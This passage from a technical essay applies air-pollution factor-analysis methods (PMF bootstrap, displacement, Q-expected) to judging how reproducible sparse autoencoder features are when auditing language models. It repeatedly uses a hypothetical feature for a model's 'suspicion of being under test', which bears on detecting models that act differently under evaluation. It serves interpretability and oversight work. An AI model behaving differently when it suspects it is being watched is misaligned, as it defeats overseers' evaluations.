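The seventh factor improved the fit for some species. It separated sodium from chlorine, and the model predicted aluminium, calcium and sodium well for the first time. But the solution became less stable. Besides the swaps and the missing matches, the bootstrap interval for copper in the copper factor ran from 0.00012 to 0.0065 micrograms, more than a fiftyfold range. Brown and colleagues advised against using seven factors.

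Brown and colleagues had less evidence for preferring six factors to five. The sixth factor grouped copper, chromium and nickel, which the five-factor solution had split between its burning and soil factors. Neither solution had any swaps. But with six factors, the combined method's interval for copper extended almost to zero, and displacement showed more rotational ambiguity than with five. They suggested that six might be the best number, but acknowledged trade-offs between the two solutions.

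Displacement did not show a problem with the seventh factor, although it had revealed the extra factor in the simulated air data. Brown and colleagues recommend displacement as a first screen, because a solution that passes may still fail the bootstrap or the combined method.

### Four factors in Las Vegas

Brown and colleagues also analysed 1,405 measurements of organic particles, each averaged over 20 minutes, from a school beside a Las Vegas freeway. With three, four and five factors, Q/Q-expected was 3.31, 2.51 and 1.97, and swaps occurred in 0%, 46% and 56% of cases under the combined method. An analyst who rejected any solution with swaps would have chosen three factors, while one who went by fit alone would have chosen five or more.

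Brown and colleagues kept four factors and called this amount of swapping between factors "not fatal to the analysis". Every bootstrap resample reproduced all four, whereas a fifth factor had a match in only 80%. Displacement intervals were wider with three factors than with four, which suggested that the three were distorted to account for the missing one. The four factors also made sense. One peaked at commuting times and closely resembled diesel exhaust, and another appeared in the evenings and contained a marker of wood smoke. The swaps showed that the solution was uncertain, and the team traced most of this uncertainty to one factor, semi-volatile oxidised particles, which made up 37% of the organic matter.

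Auditors should give less weight to whether features make sense, because SAE features that don't reappear after retraining can still have labels that score well.

### How features split and disappear

The size of an SAE's dictionary limits how many directions it can learn. The SAE's sparsity, L0, is the average number of features active on a token. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that L0 is not comparable across dictionary sizes, and also reports the share of the dictionary that is active. For example, 64 active features are 0.4% of a dictionary with 16,384 features but 0.006% of one with a million.

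Dictionary size and sparsity both affect what a feature means. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect the first letter of a word in Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had separate features for lower-case and capital L. This is feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Splitting does little harm if the auditor finds all the narrower features and counts them together.

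Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a feature fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

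*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general feature covers only the cases that have no specific feature. Training favors this arrangement because one active feature can then represent what would otherwise take two.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 35%. It also describes the opposite problem, where too small a dictionary merges features that tend to occur together. An auditor who switched to a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption would therefore get more merging. The 3% firing rate of feature 4,512, the invented suspicion feature, would depend partly on dictionary size and L0.

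### No size at which the features settle

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary stops changing, as it might if a model had a fixed list of features and the dictionary contained them all. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features and L0 between 35 and 44, and no size stood out as large enough. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error, by an amount that shrank gradually from 18% the first time to 6% the last.

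Inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one shows what the larger SAE adds. A feature that improves the reconstruction contains information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features, including one for the phrase "make sure".

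Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use one at a time, which is sparser but adds no information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the SAE with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

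A small dictionary can leave features out, and a large one can contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a size to suit the task, but acknowledge that their methods do not identify that size.

A large dictionary may also spend its capacity on a few common features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with more and more narrow features, each of which lowers the loss slightly. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE devotes $n$ dictionary entries to it. If $\beta<\alpha$, the number of distinct features that a dictionary of size $N$ discovers grows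 only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}},$$

so the discovered features become an ever smaller share of the dictionary. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they varied the strength of an artificial feature as well as its position, the SAEs soon stopped adding entries. If it does happen in real models, even a very large dictionary could miss a rare concept such as suspicion of being under test.

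### The wrong sparsity level

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a trade-off, since lower values make features easier to interpret and higher values improve reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low produces wrong features. They trained SAEs on artificial data built from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features exactly. The SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but when L0 was 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features.

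The mixing occurs because some features tend to appear together. An SAE that can use only five features at a time reconstructs the data better if each one includes a little of the others that usually accompany it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary and limited it to five active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

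They also propose a way to detect an L0 that is too low. Mixed features share components, so their decoder vectors point in more similar directions. For a dictionary of $D$ features with decoder vectors $w_i$, the average similarity is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i,w_j)\right|.$$

In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few SAE features also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

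The measure is better at ruling out L0 values than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0. In another layer, an L0 of 750 appeared to be too high for some features and too low for others. The earlier work on first letters adds to the doubt, because its cleanest features came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The SAE designs differed, but the best L0 may also depend on which feature the auditor is studying.

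### Rules for choosing the settings

One family of rules uses description length, the number of bits needed to record the data with a given model. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied this idea to the choice of dictionary size and sparsity before SAEs for language models existed. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, adapted it to SAEs. For a dictionary of $D$ features, an upper bound on the cost of one token is roughly

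$$L_0(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to identify an active feature. A larger dictionary can reduce L0 but makes each active feature more expensive to identify. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the cost is 1,405 bits. Recording the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376.

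Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Larger, sparser dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, and smaller ones learned fragments. The rule also favors splitting off a separate feature for "A and B together" only if A and B are strongly correlated, because otherwise the extra feature doesn't shorten the description.

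The comparison works only between SAEs with about the same reconstruction error, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it therefore can't be used to select L0 for a given dictionary size. For example, with 7 bits per strength, the formula gives about 584 bits for the smallest of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries and 1,035 for the largest (this calculation is not theirs), while the error falls from 2.72 to 1.14. Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable before using the rule to choose between them.

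Other researchers look at how much of the dictionary an SAE uses. In *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, an SAE with 2,048 features used 73% of them, while one with 65,536 used only 14%. The study chose the smaller size. But its data set had only 50,000 examples, so some of the unused features might have fired on a larger one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) includes dead and rarely active features among its three selection criteria. In one comparison, doubling the dictionary improved the fit but increased the share of rarely active features, so the criteria favoured different sizes.

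Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds is the closest parallel to the Sacramento analysis. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched the decoder vectors of two SAEs one to one and averaged their cosine similarities. They first used artificial data with 80 true features and SAEs with dictionaries of 160 features. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their average similarity to one another was only 0.77, because several learned features could represent the same true one. When SAEs with 80 features had to represent 800 true ones, these scores were only 0.75 and 0.60. Song and colleagues recommend using the similarity between SAEs to choose L0.

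On real models, choosing the most stable SAE would tend to favour small dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell as either the dictionary or the number of active features grew. A small dictionary may be stable and still merge separate concepts. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem in Sacramento. Five factors were at least as stable as six, and the argument for a sixth was that it improved the fit.

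Poor training can also make a large dictionary look unstable. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations with 768 dimensions and varied the number of true features. TopK SAEs recovered the dictionary with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were 3,072 true features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. A method that replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input recovered almost the whole dictionary in all 16 settings, so the usual training had missed features that could be found. A low reappearance rate at a large size therefore does not by itself show that the dictionary is too big.

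### Why Q-expected does not carry over

The test below applies Q-expected to an SAE for GPT-2. It is an inference from the two sets of equations, not a published result.

GPT-2 has 768 activations per token, and an SAE with 16,384 features has 16,384 strengths to fit to them. The formula $nm-p(n+m)$ therefore gives 768 − 16,384 = −15,616 for each token, even before subtracting the number of entries in the dictionary. Q is a sum of squares, so a negative expected value is meaningless. The formula gives a negative value whenever there are at least as many features as dimensions.

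Counting only the active features seems to solve the problem. With 64 active, each token has 768 − 64 = 704 degrees of freedom left. The dictionary adds 12.6 million parameters, but that is only about 0.03 per token over 500 million training tokens.

However, 704 is too high because the SAE also selected which 64 features to use. There are about $2^{600}$ ways to pick 64 features from 16,384, so recording the selection takes about 600 bits. The simple count leaves this out, although it is more than the 448 bits needed to record the 64 strengths at 7 bits each.

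Statisticians have studied this problem in regression. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) considers a procedure that searches many possible predictors for the best $k$, and argues that it should cost more than $k$ degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) calls the excess the search degrees of freedom. The general definition for data $y_i$ and fitted values $\hat y_i$ is

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i),$$

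where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. It measures how closely the fitted values follow the noise. Since GPT-2's activations have no measurement noise, an auditor can calculate neither $\sigma^2$ nor Q itself. Inventing an uncertainty would not help, because the ratio would then reveal little except the auditor's choice.

This loss is less serious than it seems, because Brown and colleagues relied on how much the ratio changed between solutions rather than on its level. An auditor can likewise compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs of different sizes without knowing any measurement uncertainty. In the GPT-2 experiments, however, the error fell gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop adding features.

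### Reporting a finding at several sizes

Auditors can still fit dictionaries of several sizes and compare them. For each size, they can report the reconstruction error and how often a feature reappears across seeds. They can also check whether their finding holds across sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) did this for a ranking of how strongly script, wording, language and meaning affect SAE features. The results were nearly identical with dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 features, and the ranking also held at low and high L0.

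That finding concerned whole sets of features, so it is probably more robust than a claim about a single feature. For feature 4,512, the auditors would search each dictionary for a close match. If the feature had split, they would count the prompts on which at least one of its pieces fired. They might then report that the suspicion feature from the 16,000-feature dictionary fired on 3% of prompts, that at least one of two narrower features from the 65,000-feature dictionary fired on 2.6%, and that the 262,000-feature dictionary had no close match.

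The range from 2.6% to 3% would not be a confidence interval, because the auditors would have picked the sizes and the range would leave out the dictionary with no match. Agreement between published SAEs can also be misleading if they started from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection, so auditors who use that collection should train at least a few SAEs from other seeds.

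## Resampling the data and retraining from new seeds

Training SAEs from different seeds on the same text, as researchers usually do, shows how much a dictionary depends on its starting weights but not how much it depends on the text. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular feature would appear again must first decide whether to vary the seed, the text, or both.

### Seeds, samples and sources

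| What changes | What stays the same | What the differences between runs reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Training text and its order | Different starting weights that lead to different dictionaries, some of them equally good |
| Sample of text | Seed and source of the text | Which documents the sample happened to contain |
| Source of text | Seed | How much the features depend on the kind of text |

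The PMF bootstrap resamples the data, while most SAE studies change the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their experiments don't measure the random error that comes from the choice of text. PMF's closest equivalent to changing the seed is its set of random starts, but PMF analysts keep only the best one, whereas SAE researchers study the disagreement between runs.

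Some experiments vary the starting weights and the training data together. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), a single seed controls both. Comparing runs with different seeds shows the total variation, which may be what an auditor wants, but it doesn't show how much of that variation would shrink with more training text.

Runs can also agree because they share too much of their training setup. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that a shared data order probably makes features easier to match across seeds, but they did not test the effect of reshuffling. Archetypal SAEs, which build every decoder vector from a fixed set of reference points in the data, are a more extreme case. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that their reported stability results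 from their initialization and from how researchers measure stability.

An auditor could separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the data sample by training SAEs with the same three seeds on each of three samples, nine SAEs in all. Pairs trained on the same sample would show the effect of the seed, pairs with the same seed would show the effect of the sample, and pairs that share neither would show the combined effect. This is a standard statistical design, but applying it to SAEs is a suggestion, not a published procedure.

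### Studies that change the text

The experiments of Ghosh and colleagues come closest to resampling. They trained SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations used to train their reference SAE. At 10%, the SAE design that had reached 29% strict matches on Gemma-2-2B reached only 18% on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160M. Reconstruction was already close to the reference in most cases, so an auditor couldn't have detected the difference in features from reconstruction quality.

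These experiments used samples much smaller than the reference, so they are not a bootstrap, and a missing feature could reflect too little data rather than different data. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, one has index 2,782 in both SAEs and another has index 1,507 in both. Indices are arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. If the weights were the same, a new seed would probably have reduced the agreement further.

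The samples have to be random. Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations for diversity. This raised the activations' average length by 19% to 29% on Gemma-2-2B, while random selection left it unchanged, so an SAE trained on the diverse selection learns from a different population.

An auditor can usually run the model on new documents from the same corpus to get an independent sample of full size. PMF analysts have to reuse the samples they have because they cannot measure last year's air again. If text is limited, the auditor can draw whole documents with replacement, since tokens from one document resemble each other much as consecutive days of air do. Both suggestions are inferences from the PMF routine.

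Changing the source of the training text has a large effect on which features an SAE learns. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a blog post on GPT-2 small, compares SAEs that each have 12,288 features. When only the seed changed, about 55% of features had a match. When the source changed, the share ranged from 6% to 29%. It was lowest between TinyStories (simple synthetic stories) and the web collection RedPajama, and highest between RedPajama and the Pile, another broad collection.

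The post concludes that the data set matters more than the seed, but it doesn't compare two samples from the same source. Two SAEs trained on different halves of RedPajama would also disagree to some extent, and that part of the gap would be ordinary sampling error. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the drop from 55% is due to the kind of text.

The training text also affects how well seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, and repeated this on several data sets. On Pythia 2.8B, paired SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions that the model had not been trained to follow. They suspect that unfamiliar text makes features less stable. But seeds agreed about as well or better on ordinary web text as on the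 model's own text, so the effect may be limited to unusual data. Audit transcripts can also be unusual, so an auditor who trains an SAE on them should measure seed agreement on those transcripts rather than rely on a figure from web text.

### Deciding when two features match

SAE features, like PMF factors, have no fixed order, so researchers match them using the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in one SAE and feature $j$ in another. A match usually requires a similarity of at least 0.7. Under the best-match rule, feature $i$ has a match if its highest similarity to any feature in the other SAE reaches this threshold, so several features can match the same one. One-to-one matching prevents this by first using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total similarity $\sum_i s_{i\pi(i)}$, then applying the threshold to each pair.

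EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in an earlier post that one-to-one matching of two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. The time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. The choice of rule makes little difference to the results, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, and Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches with either rule.

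Whether the rule includes the encoder matters more. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the decoder vectors and the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that pass this test, along with two looser measures, the average best similarity and the share of features whose best similarity exceeds 0.7. The paper ignores the sign of the similarity, so two opposite vectors would count as identical. Since feature strengths can't be negative, opposite vectors push the activations in opposite directions, so an auditor should keep the sign.

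An average similarity is harder to interpret than the share of features that have a match. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. That could mean that every feature has a fairly close counterpart, or that 70% have a perfect one and the other 30% average 0.33. Paulo and Belrose found something closer to the second case, with one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones.

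EleutherAI chose the threshold of 0.7 because it excluded more than 99% of the features for which matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave different partners. Chance matches above 0.7 are very unlikely. In 768 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly rotating one dictionary, which keeps the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No feature in the rotated dictionary reached 0.7.

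Even so, 0.7 is a loose standard. It allows an angle of 46 degrees between two vectors, at which each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. Li removed a feature from one layer of an image model, recorded the change in output, and repeated this with the matched feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

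In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of one-to-one pairs passed. Many of the pairs that failed were already poor matches. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, and among all pairs above that threshold, the pass rates were 59%, 79% and 89%.

Li also measured how much the two features' contributions differ at the layer itself. The relative squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

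where $c$ is the similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features fire on exactly the same tokens with the same strengths, so that $\rho = r = 1$, but their decoder similarity is only 0.7. The error is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. Even with the best possible $r$, the error can't fall to 0.25 unless $c$ is at least 0.87 (this calculation is not Li's). Li's results are for image models, but the formula applies to any SAE of this kind. An auditor who plans to remove or amplify a feature should therefore use a stricter threshold than 0.7 or compare the contributions directly.

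### How many features come back

The shared portion of features varies so much between setups that a percentage from one is a poor guide to another. The 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For two SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the shared portion was 42%. EleutherAI's earlier post gives 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer. Cho and colleagues found only 9% to 11% on Llama 3.1 8B, even though their rule ignored the encoder and was therefore easier to satisfy. They trained on 150 million tokens, which may be part of the reason, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises the overlap.

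Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M from different seeds and found that, on average, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. The features that fired most often tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one, though some unmatched features fired more often than the shared ones.

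Gerasimov and colleagues turned this into a number for each feature. They chose one of their 96 SAEs as the anchor and calculated

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N},$$

where $X_i$ is the number of other SAEs that contain a match for feature $i$ and $N$ is 95. This is the reappearance rate. Its average was about 0.75, but an average feature is not typical. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were spread between these extremes, with relatively few near the middle.

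Gerasimov and colleagues call the top group stable and the bottom group unstable. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, because unstable features often respond to fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Labels for stable features more often describe phrases or grammatical roles.

The share of unstable features depends heavily on the setup. In GPT-2, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised this share from 6% to 47%. An SAE with a penalty on total strength had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK design.

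### What happens without the unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable features in GPT-2's activations affected its predictions far more than masking unstable ones. They masked features by setting their strengths to zero before the decoder rebuilt the activations. Stable features fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, but the test more than offset this gap by masking four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the stable features also caused a much larger drop in the variance explained by the reconstruction.

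This is good evidence that unstable features contribute little to the model's general performance, but weaker evidence that an auditor can ignore them. A feature that represents suspicion of being tested might fire on one web page in a million, so masking it would barely change the average prediction loss, but it could still determine what the model does in an evaluation. The masking test would have to use the audit's own prompts to measure that effect.

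Gerasimov and colleagues also used their runs to build a more reproducible dictionary. They pooled the features from several SAEs and dropped any feature whose similarity to one already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then calculated each remaining feature's reappearance rate, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features with the highest rates, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

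The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its score for automatic labels rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its scores on two tests of targeted intervention fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same number of tokens. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the final training, so Gerasimov and colleagues infer that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

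A pooled dictionary gives auditors features that are likely to appear again. But selecting features for their high recurrence rates also selects some whose rates were high by chance, especially if the pool comes from only a few runs, and those rates will tend to fall in new runs. An auditor should therefore estimate the rates again with SAEs that did not contribute to the pool.

### Intervals for a reappearance rate

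Training 96 SAEs is impractical for a large model, and an auditor may have only two or three extra runs. If the seeds are independent, the number of matches for a given feature follows a binomial distribution. A feature with a true reappearance rate of $p$ matches in all $n$ other runs with probability $p^n$. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

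$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

For two matches out of two, this gives $\sqrt{0.025}$, or 0.16. When a feature has no match in any run, the interval runs from zero to $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

| Other runs | Lower limit if all match | Upper limit if none match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If feature 4,512 appears in both of two extra SAEs, its true match rate could still be as low as 16%. Ruling out a rate of 50% takes six matches out of six, and ruling out 90% takes 36 out of 36. A feature that matched in 71 of 95 runs, close to the average for GPT-2, would have an interval of about 65% to 83%.

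With nine SAEs, a feature found in one has only eight other runs in which to reappear, so counting all 36 pairs as trials would overstate the number. The interval also doesn't account for anything the runs have in common. If they all used the same text in the same order, the interval applies only to retraining from new seeds on that text in that order.

Knowledge about other features can narrow the answer. Suppose that feature 4,512 is drawn at random from a dictionary like the GPT-2 one, and that the middle 38% of features have rates spread evenly between 5% and 95%. By Bayes' rule, a feature that matches in two out of two runs then has about an 80% chance of being stable. This estimate depends on assuming that the feature is typical, but auditors rarely pick features at random. They also won't know the distribution of rates without many runs on the same model.

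Li reports that 11.9% of pairs passed in one setting, with an interval from 9.6% to 14.2%. Li calculated the interval by resampling the 640 features in the test and leaving the SAEs unchanged. The interval therefore shows how the share might vary with other features from the same SAEs, but not with new SAEs. The test used five SAEs, which provide little information about how the share varies between SAEs.

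### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to avoid the extra training runs altogether. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m and labelled a feature stable if it matched in both of the other runs, and unstable if it matched in neither. They then fitted a logistic regression to six statistics that anyone can calculate from one SAE:

- how often the feature fires
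- its average strength when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which they call neighbor crowding

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The six statistics together reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

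Neighbor crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816. Crowded features were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought that every seed would have to find an isolated feature, while crowded regions would leave room for different solutions. Crowded features may reappear more often simply because they have more neighbors that could pass for a match. But matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not, so most of the matches seem to be genuine.

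The predictor transferred well to larger Pythia models. On Pythia-410m it scored 0.819, against 0.831 for a predictor fitted to that model's own labels. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.414, which is worse than chance. This happened because Lim and colleagues had standardized each statistic with its average and spread from Pythia-70m, but the reconstruction statistic varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, so it outweighed the other five. When they standardized with GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which requires no labels, the score rose to 0.772, against 0.823 for a predictor fitted to GPT-2's labels.

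An auditor who reused the predictor without rescaling would have ranked unstable features above stable ones, and the single run would not have revealed the error. Training even one extra SAE on the new model would provide a check on the ranking. The amount of training also affects how well a predictor transfers. One fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same model after a billion tokens.

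The labels also make the task easier than it would be in an audit, because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two runs, which are the hardest to classify. With only two runs, the labels are noisy too. A feature with a true match rate of 50% has a 25% chance of being labelled stable and the same chance of being labelled unstable. When Lim and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds, the advantage over firing frequency grew slightly, so noisy labels don't seem to explain the result.

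A high AUROC means that the scores rank features well, but not that they are calibrated probabilities. The regression gave the stable and unstable groups equal total weight, although 76% of the labelled features were stable after a billion tokens. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance of reappearing. Auditors can use the scores to decide which features to check with more runs, but they would need to calibrate the scores before reporting them as probabilities.

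### Why a reproducible feature may not be real

A reappearance rate is the probability that the same training method will produce a similar vector again. This is not the probability that a feature is real, meaning that the model itself uses it as a unit, and neither probability can be inferred from the other.

Real features can recur in few runs, as the features confined to a plane did in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues. A modelling error shared by every run can also make false features recur often. For example, if L0 is too low, retraining on the same text from a new seed is likely to produce similar mixed features.

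The simulated air data showed both problems. The real sea-salt factor had a match in only 67% of resamples of one data set, while the two halves of the split coal factor had matches in 80% of resamples of another. An analyst who trusted the more reproducible factors would have accepted the two false coal factors before the real sea-salt factor.

To convert a match into a probability that the feature is real, an auditor would need Bayes' rule:

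$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{a\,q}{a\,q + b\,(1-q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of features in the dictionary that are real, $a$ is the probability that a real feature matches in a new run, and $b$ is the probability that a false one does. If $q$ were 50%, $a$ were 80% and $b$ were 40%, a match would raise the probability that a feature is real from 50% to 67%. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, a match would not change that probability.

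Nobody knows these three numbers for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest to testing $b$ by using a GPT-2 with random weights, which has no learned features to find. The share of stable features collapsed. A high reappearance rate is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects what the model learned in training, but the feature could still be a mixture, a fragment of a larger concept or any other error that every run repeats.

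## Measuring how far a dictionary can change without fitting worse

Retraining an SAE from new seeds shows which dictionaries the training procedure tends to find. Other dictionaries may fit the activations just as well, even if training rarely finds them. PMF analysts use displacement to look for such alternatives. A small example shows that sparsity can favour the wrong answer, so SAEs need such a test even though their strengths are sparse.

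### A rotation worked by hand

Suppose an iron-rich plant emits four units of iron for every unit of sulphur, so its profile is (4, 1), and a sulphur-rich plant has the profile (1, 4). Three air samples contain the two profiles in the amounts (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The second sample therefore measures 2 × (4, 1) + 1 × (1, 4) = (9, 6). An analyst who sees only the measurements could also explain them with the profiles (3, 2) and (2, 3).

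| Measurement | Amounts of (4, 1) and (1, 4) | Amounts of (3, 2) and (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (9, 6) | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| (6, 9) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 |

Both solutions fit exactly. Each false profile is two-thirds of one true profile plus one-third of the other, so the false solution is a rotation of the true one in the PMF sense. The true solution has six non-zero amounts and the false one has four, so an analyst who preferred the sparser solution would choose the wrong one. A penalty on total strength would also favor the false solution. With every profile scaled to length one, as in an SAE, the strengths add up to 33.0 for the true solution and 28.8 for the false one.

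Suppose the data also include a sample from a day when the sulphur-rich plant was closed, which measures (4, 1). The false profiles can reproduce it only as 2 × (3, 2) − 1 × (2, 3). PMF and most SAEs don't allow negative amounts, so this sample rules out the false solution.

It still doesn't determine both profiles. The pair (4, 1) and (2, 3) fits all four samples with six non-zero amounts, while the true pair needs seven, so choosing the sparser pair gives a wrong profile for the sulphur-rich plant. Adding a pure sample from that plant, (1, 4), rules out this alternative too. With all five samples, the true pair is the sparsest that fits exactly.

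### Which zeros block which rotations

The elementary rotations that Paatero and colleagues counted in their 2002 paper also show which zeros matter. Each is a step of size $r$ between two factors, $s$ and $u$:

$$\bar g_{is} = g_{is} + r\,g_{iu}, \qquad \bar f_{uj} = f_{uj} - r\,f_{sj}.$$

If $r$ is positive, amounts rise and profile values fall. A single species that is absent from factor $u$ but present in factor $s$ blocks the step, because its value would become negative. If $r$ is negative, amounts fall, and a single sample that contains factor $u$ but not factor $s$ blocks the step.

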